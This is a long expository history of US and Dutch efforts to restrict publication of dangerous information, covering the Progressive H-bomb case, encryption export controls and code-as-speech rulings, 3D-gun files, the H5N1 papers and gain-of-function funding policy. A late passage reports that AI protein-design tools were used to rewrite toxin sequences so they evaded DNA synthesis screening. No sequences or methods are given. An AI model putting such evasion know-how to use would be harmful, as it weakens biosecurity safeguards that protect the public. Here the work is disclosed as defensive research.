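*The Progressive* waited until September for a hearing in the appeals court, whereas the newspapers in the Pentagon Papers case had a U.S. Supreme Court ruling within weeks. On 2 July the Supreme Court refused to order a faster appeal, because the defendants had not seriously requested one until mid-June and had spent 81 days on their opening brief. A dissenting opinion blamed the appeals court for undue delay. At the hearing, the government argued for the first time that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

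Before the judges ruled, another amateur, the California computer programmer Charles Hansen, set out his own conclusions about the hydrogen bomb in an 18-page letter to Senator Charles Percy. Hansen had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, in which the winner would be the first entry the government classified. The Department of Energy classified his letter and got an order against the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter in full. The Justice Department abandoned both cases the next day, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The 1 October entry in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, records only that the appeal was dismissed.

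The government said Hansen's letter had made the case pointless. But Morland found obvious errors in the letter, and by Warren's reasoning in June, one more speculative account should have changed nothing. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that officials welcomed a way to end the case that left the born-secret doctrine intact. Knoll had said in June that Justice Department lawyers were letting reporters know they wanted to be rid of the case.

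The Progressive published Morland's article unaltered in its November issue, and remarked there that the attempt to suppress it had brought out far more technical information than the article contained. Several of the ideas the government had fought to suppress turned out to be wrong. A month later the magazine printed a page of Morland's corrections, some of which he had worked out from court papers released after the case ended.

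The injunction delayed the article by about six months, but during that time the government confirmed its main ideas, and newspapers printed the physicists' letter and Hansen's. The injunction probably did more harm than good to the effort to keep the subject from foreign weapons programmes. Officials also looked for leaks. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that the Energy Department suspected scientists at the Argonne and Livermore laboratories of helping the writers. A year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

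Because no appeals court ruled on the case, the main legal questions remain open: whether Congress may make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they exist, whether the Atomic Energy Act covers publication, and how probable a catastrophe must be before a judge may stop an article. Warren's opinion does not bind other courts because he was a trial judge, although MTSU's encyclopedia describes it as a continuing precedent. The columnist Anthony Lewis thought the six months of restraint set a dangerous precedent regardless of how the lawsuit ended.

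The participants drew opposite lessons from the case. Bethe told Kidder that if the government could not stop such articles, Congress should change the law to make it harder for people like Morland to discover secret information. DeVolpi and colleagues wanted the government to keep protecting its own weapons data but give up its claim to ideas people deduce from public sources. They thought such ideas do no damage unless officials confirm them.

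## 1977–2025: Cryptography, export licences and code as speech

In the 1970s, around the time of the dispute over the hydrogen bomb article, university researchers ended the government's near-monopoly on cryptography. Until then, most serious American work on codes had taken place inside the National Security Agency (NSA), which reads foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange encrypted messages without first sharing a secret key. Within about a year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had a practical version.

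### Academic cryptography and the NSA

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium with several papers on new cryptographic methods. A letter arrived warning that the talks might expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, which treats military cryptography as a munition. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the writer, Joseph Meyer, gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some graduate students had their faculty advisers present their papers so that their universities would back them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

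In October of that year the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received an order under the Invention Secrecy Act. It gave no reasons or end date and didn't explain how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that an Army reviewer had advised against secrecy in their case and that the NSA was responsible for the order. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, after protests. The engineers took their story to the journal *Science*, which reported it in September, and the government released the scrambler in October. Publicity seems to have helped these inventors more than any legal remedy.

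The NSA also tried to influence research through its funding. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals but reserved the right to fund them anyway. In 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded Adleman on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. MIT refused the same wording for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF negotiated different wording.

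Meanwhile, the American Council on Education had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. It proposed a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to journals, and the NSA would return them promptly, with explanations where feasible. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after that review, neither authors nor publishers had to comply. Only Davida dissented, fearing that a voluntary system would be a step towards a compulsory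 one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a security problem in two. Wallerstein reports that both cases were resolved to everyone's satisfaction, but doesn't say whether the authors changed anything. The review evidently put little burden on researchers. It is harder to tell whether it protected any secrets, since an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. It also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did, because by then other readers already had copies.

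The arrangement depended on unusual conditions. Only a few dozen people worked in the field, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year, few of which caused concern. The reviewing agency also used cryptography every day and could judge a paper's importance. Wallerstein doubted that other sciences met these conditions.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Officials feared more broadly that the Soviet Union was using American research to improve its weapons. The Defense Department and the NSF sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel on the problem, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel reported in 1982 that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

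The panel therefore argued for what it called "security by accomplishment". Secrecy slows a rival, but it also slows a country's own scientists, who need to check and build on each other's results. If the rival gets most of its technology by buying, copying or stealing products, secrecy in universities hurts the leading country more than it helps. The argument depends on the rival getting most of its technology this way, and on the leader being able to stay ahead by moving faster. It is weaker for a discovery that a hostile group could use directly, since the group could do harm without catching up with American science. The panel accepted limited restrictions in a few grey areas, where a fast-moving technology had direct military uses, its transfer would give the Soviet Union a near-term benefit, and the Soviets could not easily get it elsewhere.

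In 1985, President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control over such research, the government must classify it. Otherwise, the results remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant and review their grants periodically afterwards. Researchers therefore usually know before they begin whether their work will be restricted, unlike those subject to the born-secret rule.

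The directive bans other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so it still allows restrictions under the Atomic Energy Act and the export-control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned soon afterwards that the text and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive also does not protect research that companies fund themselves.

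The rule still stands, at least formally. The Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2010, according to the National Academies' *Overview of DOD-Sponsored Fundamental Research*, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) called it "still-current" in March. The government has since tightened control over researchers' foreign partners. In July 2026 the NSF moved to ban funded work with restricted entities, which it had previously judged case by case (Quaggin, 2026, *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*). *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. These measures are consistent with the directive's wording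 because they limit whom scientists may work with but leave them free to publish. They do conflict with its premise that open research makes the country safer.

### How export control restricts information

Export law covers information as well as goods. The State Department licenses military items and related technical data. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses, and the technology needed to develop, produce or use them. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the technology, who will receive it, where that person comes from and works, and how they plan to use it. Officials do not have to prove to a judge that a particular transfer would cause harm, and Congress has exempted most of Commerce's licensing decisions from ordinary court review.

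A transfer can count as an export without crossing a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Deemed exports can happen through training, a conversation or access to a computer.

Commerce's rules exempt information already published, and technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose the research exemption if they accept secrecy for commercial or security reasons. A scientist may therefore be free to publish worldwide information that a company engineer would need a licence to share with one foreign colleague. Because of the exemption, the system largely avoids conflict with the First Amendment. The exemption also makes practical sense, since foreigners can read a published paper anyway.

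Encryption software was an exception, because publishing it did not free it from export control. The State Department's munitions list included software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", and putting a program on the internet counted as exporting it. In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, which kept the licence requirement for software but exempted printed books. An American could therefore mail a book of encryption code to France without a licence, but needed one to send the same code on a disk.

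### *Bernstein* and *Junger*

Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method. (Mark and Scher wrongly describe it as a tool for finding security flaws.) He wanted to publish a paper about it along with the code. The State Department told him he needed a licence for both, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued in 1995. Mark and Scher quote Bernstein's argument that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or to discuss it at conferences. A federal trial judge agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

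The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one in May 1999. Source code is the text a programmer writes, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the instructions a machine runs. According to Krause (2026) in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a later appeals court opinion, the majority found that source code was expression because cryptographers used it to state their ideas precisely and to check each other's work. The dissenting judge considered it a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The majority expressed no opinion on whether object code is speech, because it had no evidence about how people used it. Mark and Scher incorrectly say the court denied that object code is speech.

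The majority decided that source code was expression, then applied much the same test as the Supreme Court had in *Freedman v. Maryland*. The licensing rules failed that test because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no final deadline once an application went to the president, and did not allow an applicant to challenge a refusal in court.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew this ruling in September 1999, less than five months after issuing it, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The government then changed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein, wrote in 2026 that its challenge helped establish the principle that "code is speech". The case did popularise the idea, but courts do not have to follow the withdrawn opinion.

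Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had more lasting success. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him he could export the printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but would need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes machines do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, the less demanding of the two usual tests. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the export rules passed that test.

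In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed people to post encryption source code online without a licence, as long as they told the government where to find it. Companies could export most commercial encryption products, however strong, after a single technical review. The government thus gave up its power to forbid the publication of code and kept only a right to notice, which it dropped in 2021 for published code that uses standard methods. The lawsuits added to the pressure for the 2000 changes, but software companies' loss of foreign customers probably mattered at least as much.

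### Files for 3D-printed guns

After encryption code, which mainly protects its users, the next major dispute concerned files for making weapons. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed export of munitions data.

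The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, refused to suspend the export rules while the case continued. Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* overstated this decision, because the majority did not rule on the free-speech claim. The majority reasoned that if the company won a temporary order and later lost the case, the files would remain online forever, but if it was wrongly kept from publishing, it could publish later. Judge Warren had compared the two possible mistakes in the same way in the *Progressive* case. The comparison was weaker here, because copies of the files had been circulating for three years.

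The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish, but several states won a court order blocking publication. In 2020 the federal government moved most of these files under the Commerce Department's rules. Commerce now requires a licence to post files for a gun, or for its frame or receiver, if they are ready to feed into a 3D printer or machine tool. Books, drawings and other published information about guns remain exempt.

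*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts that New Jersey's attorney general ordered Defense Distributed to stop publishing its files in 2018, and that the legislature then made it a crime to give unlicensed people in the state digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The company challenged the law and lost in February 2026 in the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. It still publishes its files but screens its customers to exclude people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

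Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, agreed that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that coverage is not automatic. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. That depends on the kind of code, who is sending it to whom and for what purpose, how people use it, and what, if anything, it communicates. Krause rejected a comparison between code and musical scores because a score has no purely functional use. Borrowing an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she wrote that robbing a bank may be an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it protected speech. She found a closer comparison in aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, like a compass, even though they are full of information.

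This approach avoids a weakness in the older distinction between source code and object code. A compiler turns source code into object code in seconds, and in some languages the computer appears to run the readable text directly, so whether people can read a program does not indicate how dangerous it is. But the new test is hard to apply before publication, because the same file might count as speech when a lecturer sends it to students and as a tool when a customer prints a gun with it. The ruling also requires the publisher to show that the code is expressive before the government has to justify anything, whereas *Freedman* put the burden of proof on the censor.

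The court did not decide whether gun files are speech or whether New Jersey's law is constitutional. The company's complaint did not explain what most of its files were or did, and the company had turned down a chance to add those details. Everytown Law, a gun-control group that filed a brief for the state, therefore overstated the ruling in the title *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection. That is fair for companies that previously had no protection in the Third Circuit, but the Sixth Circuit's rule is more generous to them.

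Defense Distributed's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court in Flores (2026), *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, that the decision conflicts with other circuits' rulings on code. The rulings do differ, since the Sixth Circuit protected source code in general and the Third Circuit requires evidence about each use. The Second Circuit took a middle position in a 2001 case about software that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code passing between programmers is speech but upheld the ban because the law was aimed at what the program did. The company petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By early December the justices had not said whether they would hear the case. Blackman and Flores (2026), *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, opens with a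 dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey, so the Court could take the case without ruling on code.

### What the encryption controls achieved

The NSA had feared that open research would give foreign governments codes it could not break, alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used, and reveal weaknesses in American codes. The last fear was serious because code equipment stays in service for decades. In 1982 some American machines dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

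Strong encryption spread after 2000, and it now protects web traffic, payments and the messages on most phones. Criminals and foreign governments use it too, and the police regularly complain of messages they cannot read. How much intelligence the NSA has lost is secret, so the public can see the benefits of decontrol much more easily than the harms. But in 2013, the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the agency could still often get around encryption, for example by breaking into devices or weakening technical standards.

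The controls also weakened security. American companies shipped versions of their software with short keys, which are easier to guess, so that they could sell abroad without special permission. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using ordinary workstations and a few larger computers. Twenty years later, researchers found that many websites still accepted these weak keys, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. Foreigners could also design strong codes themselves, and in 2000 the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians as its new standard.

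In 1982, Wallerstein reported a concern that foreign agents might manipulate American business data, and that too much secrecy about encryption could leave companies unable to stop them. This proved a good forecast in December 2024, when US officials responded to Chinese hackers' break-ins at American telephone companies by advising people to use encrypted messaging.

This makes a strong case against the encryption controls, but a much weaker one against controls on weapon designs or dangerous pathogens. A published cipher protects anyone who adopts it, and if an outsider finds a flaw, the designers can usually repair or replace it. Criminals can use it to hide, but they still need some other means of doing harm. Instructions for a weapon help an attacker directly, and defenders may need years to develop a countermeasure, if one is possible at all. The lesson that carries over best is that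 a licence rule restrains people who obey it, but does little once copies are abroad or foreigners can work out the same thing themselves.

Cryptography also produced knowledge that mainly helps attackers, and in this case secrecy worked for a long time. By 1974 IBM researchers designing a cipher for government use had found a powerful way to break such ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their design against it and, after talking to the NSA, kept the method secret. Academic researchers did not publish it until about 1990. For about sixteen years other designers had no warning of the attack, but potential attackers had to discover it for themselves. Only one company and one agency had to keep the secret, and both wanted to, whereas the export rules had to restrain thousands of programmers who wanted to publish.

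## 2001–2026: Dangerous biology and reviewers who can only advise

In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. Congress responded by tightening the law on who may hold dangerous microbes. Laboratories that keep anything on a government list of "select agents" must register and undergo inspections. Congress passed no comparable law on what biologists may write.

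A biological version of the Atomic Energy Act would have been hard to apply. The US government had developed nuclear weapons in its own laboratories, whereas universities, hospitals and companies worldwide study pathogens, mostly to prevent or treat disease. Much of the knowledge that could help an attacker also helps vaccine makers. Influenza research in particular depends on foreign governments, which send virus samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and expect to share in the benefits. Pathogens also occur in nature, so no government can keep them as scarce as plutonium. That makes secrecy harder to justify to scientists, but it also leaves less to stop an attacker who has the information.

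A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink met in 2002 and 2003. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, it wanted to reduce the threat of biological attack without hindering research. In March 2004 the government announced a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Miller reported in *New US board for biosecurity* that officials had chosen voluntary guidelines over rules with penalties.

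The board advises on dual-use research, meaning research done for a legitimate purpose whose results could also be used to cause serious harm. Its charter, in *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), allows up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board can't order a scientist to withhold a paper, a journal to cut one or an agency to refuse a grant. An employee of NIH, which pays for much of the research in question, calls the board's meetings and approves their agendas.

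In 2007 the board proposed a system for overseeing dual-use research, but it received no official response for more than four years. In *Restricted Science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) counted only two cases in the board's first ten years. The board quickly supported publication of work on the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, but the other case was much harder.

### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird influenza that had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. By 2011, two NIH-funded teams had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which influenza researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his result at a conference in Malta that September and sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent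 his to *Nature*.

White House security staff saw the manuscripts and alerted the health department, which asked the board for advice, according to *H5N1* (Ehrlich, 2014), an account by a retired judge who served on the board. After hundreds of hours of closed discussion, the board voted unanimously in December 2011 against publishing either paper in full. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. The government passed this on to *Science* and *Nature* as a request, which CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. Neither journal had to agree, but both held the papers back while the argument continued.

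The board still wanted some people to have the details. Health laboratories might need them to recognise a dangerous strain in birds, and the editor of *Science* would cooperate only if there was a plan to share them with responsible scientists. In a statement reprinted by the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2012), the NIH said the government was working on "a mechanism to allow secure access" for people with a legitimate need.

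The government never produced one. Somebody had to decide who qualified, but one laboratory was Dutch and the journals had readers everywhere. *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* concludes that no authority was both able and willing to decide. Export law was another obstacle, because any details left out of the papers would have lost the American exemption for published research. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a study of a later virus experiment, argues that export controls would then have kept the details from foreign health agencies, including WHO's partners in influenza work. Some of those agencies had the most use for the details because H5N1 was already circulating in birds in their countries.

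In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, and eventually extended the pause to a year. At a WHO meeting in February, the two teams presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. Both then revised their papers.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March, questioned the authors and received a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after further scientific corrections.

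NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the board's reasons. The majority and minority disagreed about whether any virus in Fouchier's paper was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority thought not, and added that the paper should leave out anything that would enable someone to make such a virus. The minority thought the modified virus seemed as harmful as the natural strain, so the paper could help an attacker almost immediately. The majority also expected the findings to improve the monitoring of wild strains and worried that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority replied that monitoring was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and that wild viruses might not evolve as the laboratory ones had.

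All 18 members agreed that the country badly needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. Without one, they had to choose between telling everyone and telling almost nobody. The new data were a good reason to reconsider, but the missing mechanism probably made the majority larger.

Board member Michael Osterholm complained that the NIH had slanted the second meeting. In CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, an NIH official replied that members had received a draft agenda on 21 March and that she could find no comments on it from Osterholm. The record does not show who was right, but the arrangement invited suspicion because the NIH ran the board and had also funded both studies. Ehrlich wanted to replace the board with a presidential commission that had its own staff and budget, could call its own meetings and would limit the funding agency's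 part in the discussion.

The government accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June. No one is known to have misused either paper, but this is weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people could have repeated the work and hardly any of them would have wanted to start a pandemic.

### The Dutch export licence

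The American debate surprised the Dutch government. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop Fouchier's paper, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), but export control was their only legal tool. European Union rules require a licence to export certain sensitive technology, including some information about dangerous pathogens. The government decided that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* counted as an export. Without a licence, Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

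The rules exempt fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work qualified. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist on dual-use research, pointed out that Fouchier had at other times presented it as a way to find vaccines or prevent bird flu, which sounds more like applied research. The distinction is a poor guide to danger, since a discovery made out of curiosity can be as harmful as one made while developing a product.

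Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012, within weeks of the American board's second vote. The Dutch officials, unlike the board, had the power to forbid the paper, but both let it through. Critics of the licence objected mainly to the principle of requiring one.

The Erasmus Medical Center went to court over that principle. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled that the government had been right to require a licence, citing international commitments against the spread of weapons. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, holding that the lower court should not have taken the case because Erasmus had received the licence it applied for.

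The appeals court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether a government may license a scientific paper. Van der Bruggen thought that researchers would still have to apply for a licence, and that anyone who objected should sue before applying. He also noted that a paper in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, although foreigners could read it online within minutes. The Dutch system therefore had much the same gap as the American rules that let a programmer send encryption code abroad in a book but not on a disk. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission that scientists could consult during their work, but the government rejected the idea in 2014 and left the task to its own offices.

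### Funding rules from 2012 to 2026

The US government instead attached conditions to research money. On the first day of the board's March 2012 meeting, the government issued a policy that required agencies to check federally funded work on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of result, such as greater transmissibility. In 2014 it gave universities matching duties. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that these rules would have caught both H5N1 projects at the proposal stage. But they did not set a higher standard for work that might start a pandemic than for less dangerous research.

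Accidents at federal laboratories in 2014, including shipments of live anthrax, added to the worry about escapes. That October the White House suspended funding for some "gain-of-function" research on influenza and two coronaviruses. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most such experiments are harmless, and the term's ambiguity has confused the debate ever since.

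The health department lifted its part of the suspension in December 2017 by adopting a framework for reviewing work expected to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A panel in the department, above the agency that wanted to fund the work, considered eight criteria. The most important was that the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Otherwise, the research would create the danger it was supposed to protect against. The agency could not fund a project if the panel refused it.

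In seven years the panel reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes and rejected one, and the other received money only for its less dangerous parts. Epstein contrasts this with a survey in which 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did work that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review.

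The number may be low because the funding agency decided what to refer. The NIH had decided that a grant supporting coronavirus research in Wuhan, China, fell outside both the suspension and the framework. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute responsible for infectious diseases, argued at a hearing over whether the work was gain-of-function research. Epstein thinks Paul and Fauci were using different definitions, and that the NIH was within its rights because the rules depended so heavily on judgement.

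In May 2024 the White House combined the earlier policies into one. The new policy broadened the definition of a dangerous pathogen and ended exemptions for vaccine and surveillance work, but dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a pandemic. Epstein considers the removal of that requirement a serious mistake, because researchers could argue that basic knowledge might some day be valuable enough to justify almost any risk.

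The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The office missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay.

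The replacement finally appeared in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, whereas earlier rules had mostly restricted it case by case. The ban covers work with any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen, if that work could seriously harm society. The possible harms include an information hazard, a risk from the spread of true information.

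Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a single review body for the whole government, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The policy calls this body independent, although the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Like the NSABB, it only makes recommendations, but an agency may not fund such a proposal without its review. To catch projects that nobody refers, the body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not dangerous.

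A scientist whose project unexpectedly becomes dangerous must stop work at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years.

| Review | Who reviews | At what stage | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSABB on H5N1, 2011–2012 | Advisory board | Before publication | None |
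| Dutch export licence, 2012 | Government export officials | Before the revised paper went to the journal | Prison or a fine for exporting without a licence |
| US policy of 2012 | Funding agency | Before and during funded work | Conditions on the grant, or no grant |
| US health department framework, 2017 | Department panel above the funding agency | Before funding | No grant if the panel refuses |
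| US policy of 2024 | Department-level panel for the most dangerous work | Before funding | No grant if the work fails the criteria |
| US policy of 2026 | One body for the whole government, after the institution's own review | Before funding, with yearly checks by the institution | Loss of grants and up to five years' ineligibility |

The 2026 policy mentions journals only briefly, saying that they "should consider" special procedures for such papers and that editors "could consider" stricter review. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow the rules, and it acknowledges that Congress would have to act to stop all such research. It still permits purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves certain foreign institutions or people. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring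 AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House would monitor the use of AI in biology without banning it. The NSABB was already responsible for studying such risks, but the NIH's page on the board lists only five voting members and no meeting after November 2024.

Scientists on both sides of the debate have criticised the wording. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, as warning that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks its purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The text may explain Lipsitch's warning. The policy presents a flat ban, but a footnote requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against possible harms, so researchers cannot tell from the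 definition alone whether their experiment is forbidden.

Huxiu reports that 40 projects stopped in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies issue their guidance and set up the review process. It gave them until 18 October 2026 to create the review body and until 17 November to send institutions their instructions.

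### Managed access to sensitive data

Private organisations later built, in a different field, the sharing mechanism that the government had failed to build in 2012. Companies that make DNA to order often screen requests for sequences that match known toxins or pathogens. In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, tested whether AI tools could rewrite the sequence for the toxin ricin so that the screening missed it. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that nearly all the potentially harmful sequences the researchers sent to four companies passed the screening. A White House biosecurity official read the researchers' draft and informally advised them not to distribute it.

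The researchers kept the finding confidential while they worked with screening companies on a fix. The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* that October and covered more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins. The updated software caught most of the variants that had been getting through, but WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that it still missed a small fraction. The researchers did not make any of the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been toxic.

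*Science* published the paper without the most sensitive data and code. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds that material and vets requests for it. Applicants have to explain who they are, where they work and why they want it. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be and requires more from applicants for the higher tiers. Approved users sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The arrangement also provides for the release of material that is no longer sensitive, a successor organisation if IBBIS closes, and an endowment to pay the running costs.

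The authors and the journal agreed in advance on who would decide, the question over which the H5N1 plan had failed. This case was also easier, because the people who most need the data are a fairly small group who build and test screening software, whereas the H5N1 details might have been useful to health laboratories in dozens of countries. And most of the benefit had arrived before publication, when the companies repaired their software.

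Other researchers have to apply for access and wait, and an organisation with no public mandate may turn them down. Scientists without a well-known employer will probably find it hardest to prove that they are legitimate. Readers without access cannot fully check the findings, and even those with access may be unable to publish all the evidence for a correction. These burdens seem acceptable for one dataset, but they would grow quickly if journals used the method routinely. Each additional approved user could also leak the data.

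### Reviewing the proposal or the finished paper

By the time the NSABB saw the H5N1 papers, Fouchier had announced his main result in public, and the journals' editors and reviewers had the details. The board concluded that agencies should identify such research long before a manuscript is ready. Reviewers of a proposal can ask for a safer experiment, and if they refuse funding, there may be no dangerous result to hide. Early review also addresses the risk of laboratory escapes, which decisions about publication cannot prevent.

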